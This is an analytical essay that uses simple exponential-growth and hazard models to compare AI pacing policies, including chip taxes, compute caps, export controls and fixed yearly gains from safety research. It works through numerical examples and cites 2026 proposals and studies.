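# Comparing AI policies in simple models of exponential growth

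## The question and the basic growth model

A growth model of AI progress treats the capability of AI systems as a single quantity that rises over time by a fixed rule. The simplest rule is exponential growth, in which the quantity multiplies by the same factor over every equal period. Analysts use such models to compare policies that might delay or reduce the dangers of fast progress. They represent each policy as a change to one of the model's terms or parameters (a policy lever) and calculate how the result changes. They usually model compute governance (rules that limit, tax, allocate or monitor the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI) as slowing growth. They usually model safety research (work that makes AI systems less likely to cause harm at a given capability) as a fixed gain each year.

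In 2026, people inside and close to the AI industry called for pacing, which means deliberately moderating when developers build AI systems above a given capability. In July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four options for domestic regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that such rules would bind, also argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, found three claims implicit in the letter: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would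 pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. Growth models are mostly relevant to the third claim.

The proposals differ most in how much time they would gain. AI Futures Project estimates that the US acting alone could gain "at most a year or so", and that international agreements could gain years, perhaps decades. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) multiplied those 14 days by six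 further generations of models and got 84 days, assuming in the rule's favour that no progress happens during the waits. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, instead described a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, in a remark reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

### Exponential growth and the danger level

Let C stand for capability and t for time in years. The basic model has one equation:

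dC/dt = gC

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. The right side makes that speed proportional to the current level, and the constant g is the growth rate, the proportional increase per unit of time. Analysts use this equation because several measures of AI progress have roughly followed it, but it includes no theory of why AI improves.

Dividing both sides by C leaves g alone on the right, and on the left the rate of change of ln C, the natural logarithm of capability. So ln C climbs by g every year, in a straight line. Undoing the logarithm gives the solution, where C₀ is capability at the start:

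C(t) = C₀e^(gt)

The doubling time is the t at which e^(gt) equals 2, which is ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.693/g. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios (1 to 10 takes up as much space as 10 to 100), the curve is a straight line whose slope depends only on g. On an ordinary scale, the same curve looks flat for a long time and then very steep, even though the proportional growth rate never changes.

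To turn the curve into a date, the model needs a danger level, C*: the capability at which it assumes that existing safeguards stop being adequate. Setting C(T) equal to C* and solving for T gives

T = ln(C*/C₀)/g

The running example is a capability index that starts at 1, doubles every six months and has a danger level of 100. Its growth rate is 0.693/0.5 = 1.386 per year, so it quadruples annually. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.605, so the index reaches the danger level after T = 4.605/1.386 = 3.32 years.

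| Years from the start | Capability index |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 2.82 | 50 |
| 3 | 64 |
| 3.32 | 100 |

These numbers are illustrative, since an index of 1 doesn't correspond to any actual system and nobody knows that safeguards would fail at 100 times that level. But two features of the arithmetic matter for policy. First, half of the climb to the danger level happens in the last six months, so a regulator who waits until the index reaches 50 has one doubling left. Second, T is much more sensitive to proportional errors in the doubling time than in the danger level. If the true danger level is ten times higher, at 1,000, T moves from 3.32 to 4.98 years, and it moves just as far if the doubling time is nine months instead of six.

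### Hazard

A model with a single danger level assumes that there is no risk below that level and that safeguards are inadequate above it. Actual risks are unlikely to all begin at the same level. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list several distinct routes to catastrophe, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls it, and preventive war between states, and point out that these could occur at different stages of development.

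Many models therefore use a hazard: the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Summing the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. To get from H to a probability, cut the period into short intervals. The chance of coming through one interval is 1 minus its hazard, and the chance of coming through all of them is the product of these terms, which approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink. The probability of catastrophe is what remains:

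P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1 per cent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of 11.3 per cent. Adding up the monthly hazards would give 12 per cent, which is slightly too high because the catastrophe can happen only once. The difference grows with H.

One per cent a month is also the limit that AI Futures Project floats for regulation, in numbers it offers "for the sake of example". Its assumed path from the full automation of coding to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might cut that to about 40 per cent while the US stays ahead of China, which the group translates, for three frontier companies, into an average of roughly 1 per cent a month each. The formula bears this out if the companies' hazards simply add: three times 1 per cent for 18 months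 makes H = 0.54 and P = 42 per cent. (For comparison, the group mentions that US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. One per cent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour.)

But the calculation holds only for a period of about 18 months, and pacing is meant to lengthen that period. If the period grows by the year that the group thinks domestic rules could add, the same monthly limit lets the probability rise to 59 per cent. Keeping it at 40 per cent would require a monthly limit nearer 0.6 per cent. More generally, if the hazard stayed at 1 per cent a month however slowly capability rose, stretching one year of development to five would raise the probability of catastrophe from 11 to 45 per cent. Slowing down reduces the danger only if it lowers the monthly hazard enough to outweigh the extra months, so a useful model of delay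 has to make the hazard depend on capability, safety research or both.

### The trends that the models borrow

Outside a stylised example, g has to come from data. Modellers draw on three kinds of measurement, which do not measure the same thing.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model, is the most physical of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and outputs of AI development, has estimated that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, doubling every five to six months. The running example sits at the slow end of that range. Epoch has also estimated that better algorithms each year roughly triple what a given amount of compute can do. Together, the two estimates imply that effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) doubles in a little over three months. These figures are older,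 and they measure inputs, not how much capability each doubling adds.

Time horizons are a closer measure of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models a large set of tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in this update the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Only months earlier, Fist and Khan had used a doubling time of seven months. If the danger level were a hundred times the current horizon, or about two working years,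 it would be 3.9 years away with a seven-month doubling time and two years away with a 3.6-month one.

There are good reasons not to treat the horizon as a measure of everything AI can do. METR's update included work that calls for judgment, and the models did badly at it. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that real research tasks are messier than benchmarks and that models can complete only much shorter ones. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon, at 80 per cent success, grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, a g taken from benchmarks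 is too high for the capability that matters most, and every date computed from it is too early.

The third measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a score of 167 for that model. Epoch's score for GPT-5, from August 2025, was 150. The increase works out to about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's trend of about 15 since April 2024.

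It is disputed whether the pace has recently changed. In November METR reported on several months of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems speeding up AI research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that, on public models alone, one can still argue that the rate has stayed the same apart from a single jump, but the unreleased models contradict this. Outsiders cannot check this well because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. A modeller in late 2026 therefore has to choose between a well-documented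 public trend and a faster private one that readers must largely take on trust.

An index that gains 15 points a year sounds linear, and a horizon that doubles every few months is plainly exponential, yet both can describe the same progress. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year. If the index gains 15 points over the same year, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points, and the index behaves like a logarithm of the horizon. The running example converts in the same way. Let each doubling of its index count for 7.5 points on a second scale. That scale then rises by a steady 15 points a year, the danger level lies 49.8 points above the start, and the date comes out at 3.32 years as before. (The conversion assumes that the points per doubling stay constant, which is an empirical matter and one that Naam's criticism touches.)

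Calling growth "linear" or "exponential" means little unless the scale is specified. This matters when a model compares a fixed yearly gain from safety research with compounding capability, because measuring safety on one scale and capability on the other determines the result in advance. A gain of fifteen points a year on a logarithmic index multiplies the underlying quantity by a constant factor each year, while a gain of fifteen units a year on the quantity itself becomes proportionally smaller as the quantity grows.

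### The safety range and the capability frontier

These comparisons build on an older framework from the essayist Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on the subject in his own name. The capability frontier is the level of the most capable systems that exist, and the safety range is the range of capability that people can handle safely. Development is safe as long as the safety range stays ahead of the frontier. Carlsmith names three things that help keep it there: safety progress, which extends the range; risk evaluation, which lets developers estimate how close they are to its edge; and capability restraint, which holds the frontier back. The case for restraint is that safety progress takes time, and developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next one will not be fatal. Handing the safety work to AI systems speeds it up, but those systems need time as well.

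In the growth model, C is the frontier and S is the edge of the safety range, with the condition that S stays above C. The running example is the special case where S stays at 100. In that case, safety's lead is easiest to read in years, as ln(S/C)/g. The lead starts at 3.32 years. After two years, when the frontier has reached 16, it is down to 1.32 years, although S is still more than six times C.

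One objection to this picture is that S may depend on C. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but consider this one of the better arguments for it. Researchers learn how to make advanced systems safe partly by studying them and partly by using them to do research, so slower capabilities progress could also slow safety progress and reduce the gain from the delay. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then, but that a pause makes more sense with today's models. AI Futures Project argues that a month gained late, when capable AI can help with safety research, is worth more than a month gained early. If so, two policies that each delay reaching the danger level by a year can have very different effects on S, and ranking them by delay alone would miss this difference.

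Nobody can observe S directly either, so Carlsmith puts particular weight on "building the brakes", his term for preparing ways to restrain AI development before anyone knows whether safety will require using them.

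## Representing compute governance: a lower level, a lower growth rate or a cap

Proposals for such brakes usually focus on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but AI chips are physical goods that come from a few companies, so officials can count them, deny people access to them and find the large data centres that run them. The possible rules it lists include an international chip registry, physical limits on how many chips can work together, and measures to change the overall pace of AI progress.

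Modellers often use the phrase "multiplicative slowdown" for three different effects of compute governance rules. A rule that "slows AI by 30 per cent" might make capability 30 per cent lower at every date or make it grow 30 per cent more slowly. In the running example, the slower growth causes more than five times as much delay as the lower level. A rule might also cap compute, so that compute stops contributing to growth.

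### Three changes to the curve

Assume for the moment that capability is proportional to compute and that nothing else drives it. If a rule divides capability by a factor k and leaves the growth rate alone, the curve becomes C(t) = (C₀/k)e^(gt). It reaches the danger level at T + ln k/g, where T is the old date, so

delay = ln k/g

This is a level effect, so every later capability arrives late by the same amount, which is the time growth needs to make up the lost factor. In the running example, a 30 per cent cut makes k equal to 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing its natural logarithm, 0.357, by the growth rate of 1.386 per year gives a delay of 0.257 years, or 3.1 months. A tenfold cut gives a delay of 19.9 months.

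If a rule instead lowers the growth rate by a fraction c, the new rate is g(1 − c) and the danger level arrives at T/(1 − c). Subtracting T leaves

delay = T·c/(1 − c)

With c at 0.3, the delay is 3.32 × 0.3/0.7 years, or 17.1 months. This is a growth effect, so it increases with the distance to the danger level. If the danger level were 1,000 instead of 100, the same rule would add 25.6 months, while the 30 per cent cut in level would still add 3.1. The longer a government waits, the shorter the delay. After two years, when the index has reached 16 and 1.32 years remain, cutting the growth rate by 30 per cent adds only 6.8 months. Once the danger level is less than about seven months away, the cut in level adds more time than the cut in growth rate.

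A cap on compute sets g to zero from the day it binds. If it binds below the danger level, the index never reaches that level, so the delay is infinite. This result depends on compute being the only source of growth.

Comparing a 30 per cent cut in level with a 30 per cent cut in growth is also a little unfair, because the reduction in compute from slower growth keeps getting larger. By the time the slower curve reaches 100, after 4.75 years, the original curve would have reached 720, so the growth cut has removed 86 per cent of the compute that would otherwise exist. An analyst should check how large this reduction becomes before treating the two rules as equally strict.

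### Which rules do what

If buyers' budgets go on growing as before, a worldwide 100 per cent tax on AI chips would lower the level of compute but not its growth rate. Doubling the price halves the compute they can buy, which delays progress by a single doubling time. It is easy to overestimate this delay by mistaking the one-off reduction for slower growth. The delay is six months in the running example, and a little over three months if effective compute grows as fast as Epoch AI has estimated.

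A government could still use a tax to change the slope, but it would have to keep raising the rate. To cut growth by 30 per cent in the running example, the price including tax would have to rise by 52 per cent a year relative to the untaxed price. When the index reached 100, the tax would stand at about 620 per cent. A few months may also be worth having, depending on what people do with them. (These figures assume that nobody buys chips or trains models in an untaxed country.)

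Other rules need similar care. The table gives the most natural translation of each.

| Rule | Change in the model |
| --- | --- |
| Chip tax at a fixed rate | Lower level |
| Chip tax at a steadily rising rate | Lower growth rate |
| Export control that makes compute dearer in one country | Lower level in that country |
| Export control that bars each new generation of chips | Lower growth rate in that country |
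| Fixed limit on the chips sold each year | Growth rate that keeps falling |
| Fixed limit on the size of training runs | Cap on training compute, once developers reach it |
| Pause on training frontier models | Cap on training compute; a halt to algorithmic progress only if the pause covers research |

A fixed limit on chip supply is much looser than a cap because chips accumulate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate and no chips wore out, the existing stock would equal about 1.1 years of current sales. If sales were then frozen at today's rate, the stock would grow by 92 per cent in the first year, 48 per cent in the second and 32 per cent in the third, compared with 150 per cent a year without the freeze.

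A limit on the size of training runs leaves most of a company's compute unrestricted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A limit on chips would restrict this work as well as the final training runs.

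### Growth accounting

Compute is not the only thing that grows. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. They also observed that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply. Effective compute is therefore the product A × K, with K for compute and A for algorithmic efficiency. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the growth rates add:

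g = g_A + g_K

Economists call this kind of decomposition growth accounting. Let s be compute's share of total growth, g_K/g. Cutting compute growth by a fraction c lowers total growth by a fraction sc, and the delay becomes T·sc/(1 − sc).

Suppose the index in the running example is effective compute, and compute supplies half of its growth. Compute and algorithms then each double once a year. A 30 per cent cut in compute growth lowers total growth by 15 per cent and delays the danger level by 7.0 months, compared with 17.1 months in the simpler model. A cap that binds today halves total growth, so the danger level arrives after 6.64 years instead of 3.32. A cap at four times today's compute binds only after two years and delays the danger level by 1.32 years.

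The one-off cut is the exception, because removing 30 per cent of compute lowers effective compute by 30 per cent however growth is split between its two sources. Both sources then help to make up the loss, so the delay is still 3.1 months.

Because the growth rates add, rules on compute and rules on algorithms reinforce each other. Cutting the growth of either by 30 per cent gives a delay of 7.0 months. Cutting both by 30 per cent gives 17.1 months, more than the sum of the two separate delays. But governments have fewer ways to slow algorithms, since ideas are harder to count and confiscate than chips. The options include publishing less, tightening security at AI companies and limiting the research itself.

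Better algorithms also weaken a cap. To hold the index constant in the running example, a regulator would have to halve the permitted training compute every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, the limit would have to be 27 to 216,000 times lower after three years. Regulators would also have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips, which would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, that would cut the cost of reaching a given capability by about three-quarters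 each year.

The factor of 60 is a catch-up rate, which is how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates it by tracking the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each level. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, cautions that algorithms may reduce the training compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. A regulator who sets a training threshold needs the catch-up rate, because the threshold has to stop latecomers too, but the date at which the best system reaches the danger level depends on the frontier's growth rate.

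### Estimates of the split

An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), found that compute and algorithms contributed about equally to progress in image classification. It estimated that better algorithms halved the compute required every nine months, with a confidence interval of four to 25 months.

For language models, the estimates of the yearly fall in required compute that Cunningham and colleagues collect include factors of 3, 3.5 and 10. The factor of 3, which they use in their own calculation, counts only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The other two cover everything developers do to improve a model. The 3.5 comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also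 described the fall as severalfold, possibly tenfold or more, and counted better data as part of it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) has a central estimate of 6. It combines 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models into a single capability scale, on which the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year. To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, it uses three families of Llama models, each made up of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. On average, each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 units of capability. Frontier models also improved by 0.297 units a year that compute did not explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6.

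The next table applies these estimates to the running example. It assumes that training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, in the middle of the usual range. Only the split comes from the data, and total growth stays at 1.386. Both rules start at once.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Factor per year | Compute's share of growth | Delay if compute growth falls by 30% | Delay if compute stops growing |
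| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used by Cunningham and colleagues in their own calculation | 3 | 58% | 8.4 months | 4.5 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 55% | 7.8 months | 4.0 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 46% | 6.3 months | 2.8 years |
| Highest in Cunningham and colleagues | 10 | 40% | 5.4 months | 2.2 years |

Assuming an even split between compute and algorithms looks reasonable against these central estimates, but each estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues think better algorithms might add anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 of the total 0.55 units a year at a fixed level of compute. Compute's share could then be anywhere from 9 to 82 per cent, and cutting its growth by 30 per cent could cause a delay of anywhere from one month to 13. Most of that uncertainty comes from the Llama comparison, because one of the three families implies much faster algorithmic progress than the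 other two.

### Whether algorithms need compute

All of these delay calculations assume that algorithms would improve just as fast with less compute. Ho and colleagues also assume that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, because they did not have enough data to test this.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and their results suggest that it is wrong. They started from an earlier estimate that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed or replaced individual innovations in a small model and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. With other innovations from the literature included, the total at small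 scale was still less than a factor of 100.

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain by comparing models of different sizes. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, increased their advantage over the older LSTM networks as compute grew. They needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one standard of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the researchers estimated that the switch to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes supplied 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

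Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could mislead a growth accountant. Suppose researchers make one discovery whose advantage over the old method grows with scale. If compute then rises every year, so does the measured advantage, and researchers seem to keep making new discoveries. If compute were frozen, much of this apparent progress would stop. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

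I would not read the 88 per cent as the share of algorithmic progress that a cap would remove, though.

Switching to Transformers already gave a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels, so much of the total gain did not depend on later growth in compute. The experiments were also small, with models of at most 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolations. The study does not cover reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

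Compute could also matter because researchers need it to test ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original experiments required. Half of them would have fit under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2 (2019), or under a limit of eight high-end chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his count leaves out failed experiments and the private work of closed companies, and it gives minor refinements the same weight as the Transformer. The compute used to develop new innovations has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so a fixed cap would exclude more of them over time.

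These two findings are more compatible than they seem. In Barnett's data, the experiments behind the original Transformer ran on a single machine with eight chips, so a strict cap on research compute would probably not have prevented its invention. But a cap on training compute would have kept developers from getting most of the Transformer's benefits. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly finds in its own tests that some innovations help even with little compute, but the most valuable ones depend on large amounts of it. It concludes that export controls may slow progress without fully preventing it.

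In the running example, the dispute over how much algorithmic progress depends on compute changes the estimated delay by about ten months. If algorithmic progress is independent of compute, cutting compute growth by 30 per cent causes a delay of 7.0 months. If half of algorithmic growth rises and falls with compute growth, the delay is 11.6 months. If all of it does, total growth falls by the full 30 per cent and the delay is back to 17.1 months.

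### A forecast of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues model what would happen to METR's time horizon if compute grew more slowly after 2025, assuming that all algorithmic progress depends on compute. Their slowdown comes from limits on what a company can spend, but a legal limit on compute growth would enter the model in the same way.

They begin with two stylised facts, or simplified summaries of the data. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and the compute used for research and development both grew at roughly constant rates. To estimate compute, they reconstruct OpenAI's spending from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They then convert dollars into operations, partly by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how intensively it used them.

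The model has two equations. Let Y be the time horizon, K training compute, X experimental compute and A algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × K)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) X^λ

The first makes the horizon depend on effective compute through some function F. In the second, λ is a research elasticity, which sets how strongly the speed of algorithmic progress responds to experimental compute, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to X^λ/A^β. When experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles down only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, that is, if λg_X = βg_A. So

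g_A = (λ/β)g_X

If algorithms grow more slowly than this, the ratio rises and their growth speeds up, and the reverse happens if they grow faster. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment takes months.

Now let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by one per cent and algorithms stay the same. The horizon then grows at ε(g_K + g_A). If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g_R, substituting for g_A gives

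g_Y = ε(1 + λ/β)g_R

Both g_Y and g_R were roughly constant, so ε must have been too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Growth accounting would attribute part of the horizon's growth to algorithms, but in the model compute produces that part too.

One-off cuts are also more effective in this model, because having less experimental compute slows algorithmic progress for a while, which adds to the direct loss. If λ/β equals 1 in the running example, the split remains half and half, and the delay from a 30 per cent cut eventually doubles from 3.1 to 6.2 months, which is how long compute itself takes to grow back.

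To test whether ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The log of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the log of compute, over about four orders of magnitude, with similar slopes in both families. But they inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

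The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. Compute growth is projected to stay close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slow. As a result, AI reaches a time horizon of one month at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it reaches the same horizon seven years later than the trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins, as the formula for a growth effect predicts.

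The result is sensitive to the shape of F. When Whitfill and colleagues allow for the flattening in their data, the delay to a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model has a smaller effect. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

A harder problem is that two steady trends over the same six years cannot show that one caused the other, and staff and investment were also growing. The proportionality comes from the equations, and comparing model families cannot distinguish this model from others with constant ε.

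The trend has also sped up since. At the old doubling time of seven months, a one-month horizon in 2029 implies a one-week horizon in about 2028, yet METR's November update already puts the best models at about a working week. If the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, its growth rate has almost doubled. If that rate were strictly proportional to the growth rate of compute, compute growth would have almost doubled too. Epoch AI's figures on chip sales show no such jump. Global sales are only a rough guide to one company's research compute, but they suggest that something besides compute is contributing to the faster trend.

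The model treats compute as the only bottleneck in research, so AI systems that do research cannot speed up algorithmic progress in the model. METR thinks this kind of speed-up explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If METR is right, slower compute growth would delay AI progress by less than this forecast implies, unless it also deprived those systems of the compute they run on.

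## Representing safety research, and whether compounding growth overtakes it

In simple models, a rule on compute changes how fast capability grows, while safety research adds a fixed amount each year to the level of capability that people can handle safely. Capability compounds, but whether it overtakes that level depends heavily on the scale on which research adds its fixed amount, and on whether that amount stays fixed.

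### A fixed gain each year

Suppose research raises the danger level by r units a year. After t years the danger level stands at C* + rt, and a capability index that started at 1 reaches it when

e^(gt) = C* + rt

The index e^(gt) always overtakes the line C* + rt eventually, however large r is. The series for the exponential function is e^x = 1 + x + x²/2 + ..., and every term is positive when x is positive, so e^(gt) is larger than g²t²/2. Dividing g²t²/2 by t gives g²t/2, which rises without limit, while dividing the line by t gives C*/t + r, which falls towards r. So g²t²/2 eventually overtakes the line, and e^(gt) must too because it is larger.

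No simple formula gives the exact date, but there is a good approximation. The old date, without research, is T = ln C*/g. By then research has added about rT, so put C* + rT on the right-hand side and take logarithms:

delay ≈ (1/g)·ln(1 + rT/C*)

In the running example, 10 units a year give a calculated delay of about 2.5 months. The exact delay is 2.6 months, because research continues to raise the danger level during the delay. Repeating the calculation with the new date in place of T removes nearly all of the error. Doubling the effort to 20 units gives 4.8 months, slightly less than twice as much. Because of the logarithm, returns diminish sharply at higher levels of effort, with 100 units a year giving 15 months and 1,000 units giving three years.

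### Research against slower growth

Exponential growth eventually overtakes linear progress in safety research at any positive growth rate. Cutting the growth rate by 30 per cent leaves it at 0.97 a year, so the index still reaches 100, but 17.1 months later. Unless they stop growth altogether, rules on growth only delay this outcome, as research does, so the theorem about what happens eventually is no reason to prefer one to the other.

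Research looks weak here because of the relative sizes of the two policies. Raising the danger level by 10 units a year gains as much time as a 6 per cent cut in growth. To match the 30 per cent cut, research would have to raise the danger level by 131 units a year, more than doubling it in the first year. Nobody knows whether a real research programme would come closer to 10 units a year or 131, and the model can't be used to find out.

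Combining the levers gives a more useful result.

| Policy from the start | Years until the index reaches the danger level | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research adds 10 units a year | 3.54 | 2.6 months |
| Research adds 20 units a year | 3.72 | 4.8 months |
| Growth falls by 30% | 4.75 | 17.1 months |
| Growth falls by 30% and research adds 10 units a year | 5.18 | 22.2 months |
| Growth falls by 30% and research adds 20 units a year | 5.51 | 26.3 months |

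Together, the growth cut and 10 units of research cause a delay of 22.2 months, compared with 19.7 months if their separate delays are added. Slower growth gives the researchers more years to work, and each unit they add causes a longer delay because the index takes longer to climb through it. For small r the delay from research is roughly rT/(gC*), and T is proportional to 1/g, so the delay rises with the square of the slowdown. With slower growth, the 10 units add 5.2 months, about twice as much as they do without the growth cut.

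Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the argument behind this arithmetic in their case against racing. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have AI systems of any given capability for half as long before stronger ones replace them, so they make less safety progress at every level. They add that much safety research evaluates risks, through tests for dangerous capabilities or audits for hidden objectives, and that learning a system is unsafe is of little use if nobody can stop its release. The equation leaves out this dependence. Such work contributes almost nothing to r unless developers can hold back, in which case it may contribute a great deal.

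### The scale on which research adds

So far, research has added units to a capability index that grows by multiplication. Suppose instead that research multiplies the danger level by a fixed factor e^ρ each year. If ρ is less than g, the gap between the index and the danger level shrinks at the rate g − ρ on a logarithmic scale, and the index reaches the danger level after ln C*/(g − ρ) years. If ρ is at least as large as g, the index never reaches the danger level.

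The next table compares the two assumptions for research programmes that achieve exactly the same in their first year.

| Rise in the danger level in the first year | Delay if research adds the same units every year | Delay if research adds the same proportion every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 100 to 110 | 2.6 months | 2.9 months |
| From 100 to 200 | 14.8 months | 39.9 months |
| From 100 to 400 | 24.6 months | Never reaches the danger level |

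The choice of scale determines the outcome for a strong programme but hardly matters for a weak one, because the index then reaches the danger level before the two assumptions give very different results.

People who disagree about safety often measure capability growth on different scales without saying so. One side says that each new model exceeds its predecessor by a larger margin than the last one did, so supervision keeps getting harder. The other takes the logarithm of the same data and finds equal steps. The right scale depends on whether a safety method that works today would fail after capability grows by a certain amount or after it doubles a certain number of times.

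Hazard models avoid some of this trouble by measuring research by the danger it removes. Let safety knowledge S be a stock that multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). Adding ln 2, or 0.693, to S therefore halves the hazard. If research adds σ a year to the stock, and growing capability raises the unprotected hazard at the rate a, then

λ(t) = λ₀e^(at)·e^(−σt) = λ₀e^((a−σ)t)

Knowledge grows linearly and danger grows exponentially, but knowledge can keep up because it appears in the exponent of the hazard. The two effects cancel exactly when σ equals a, and the hazard falls forever if σ is larger.

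Take a hazard that starts at 1 per cent a month and would double every year without research.

| Research | Hazard after five years | Probability of catastrophe within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32% a month | 99.5% |
| Halves the hazard every two years | 5.7% a month | 80% |
| Halves the hazard every year | 1% a month | 45% |
| Halves the hazard every six months | 0.03% a month | 15% |

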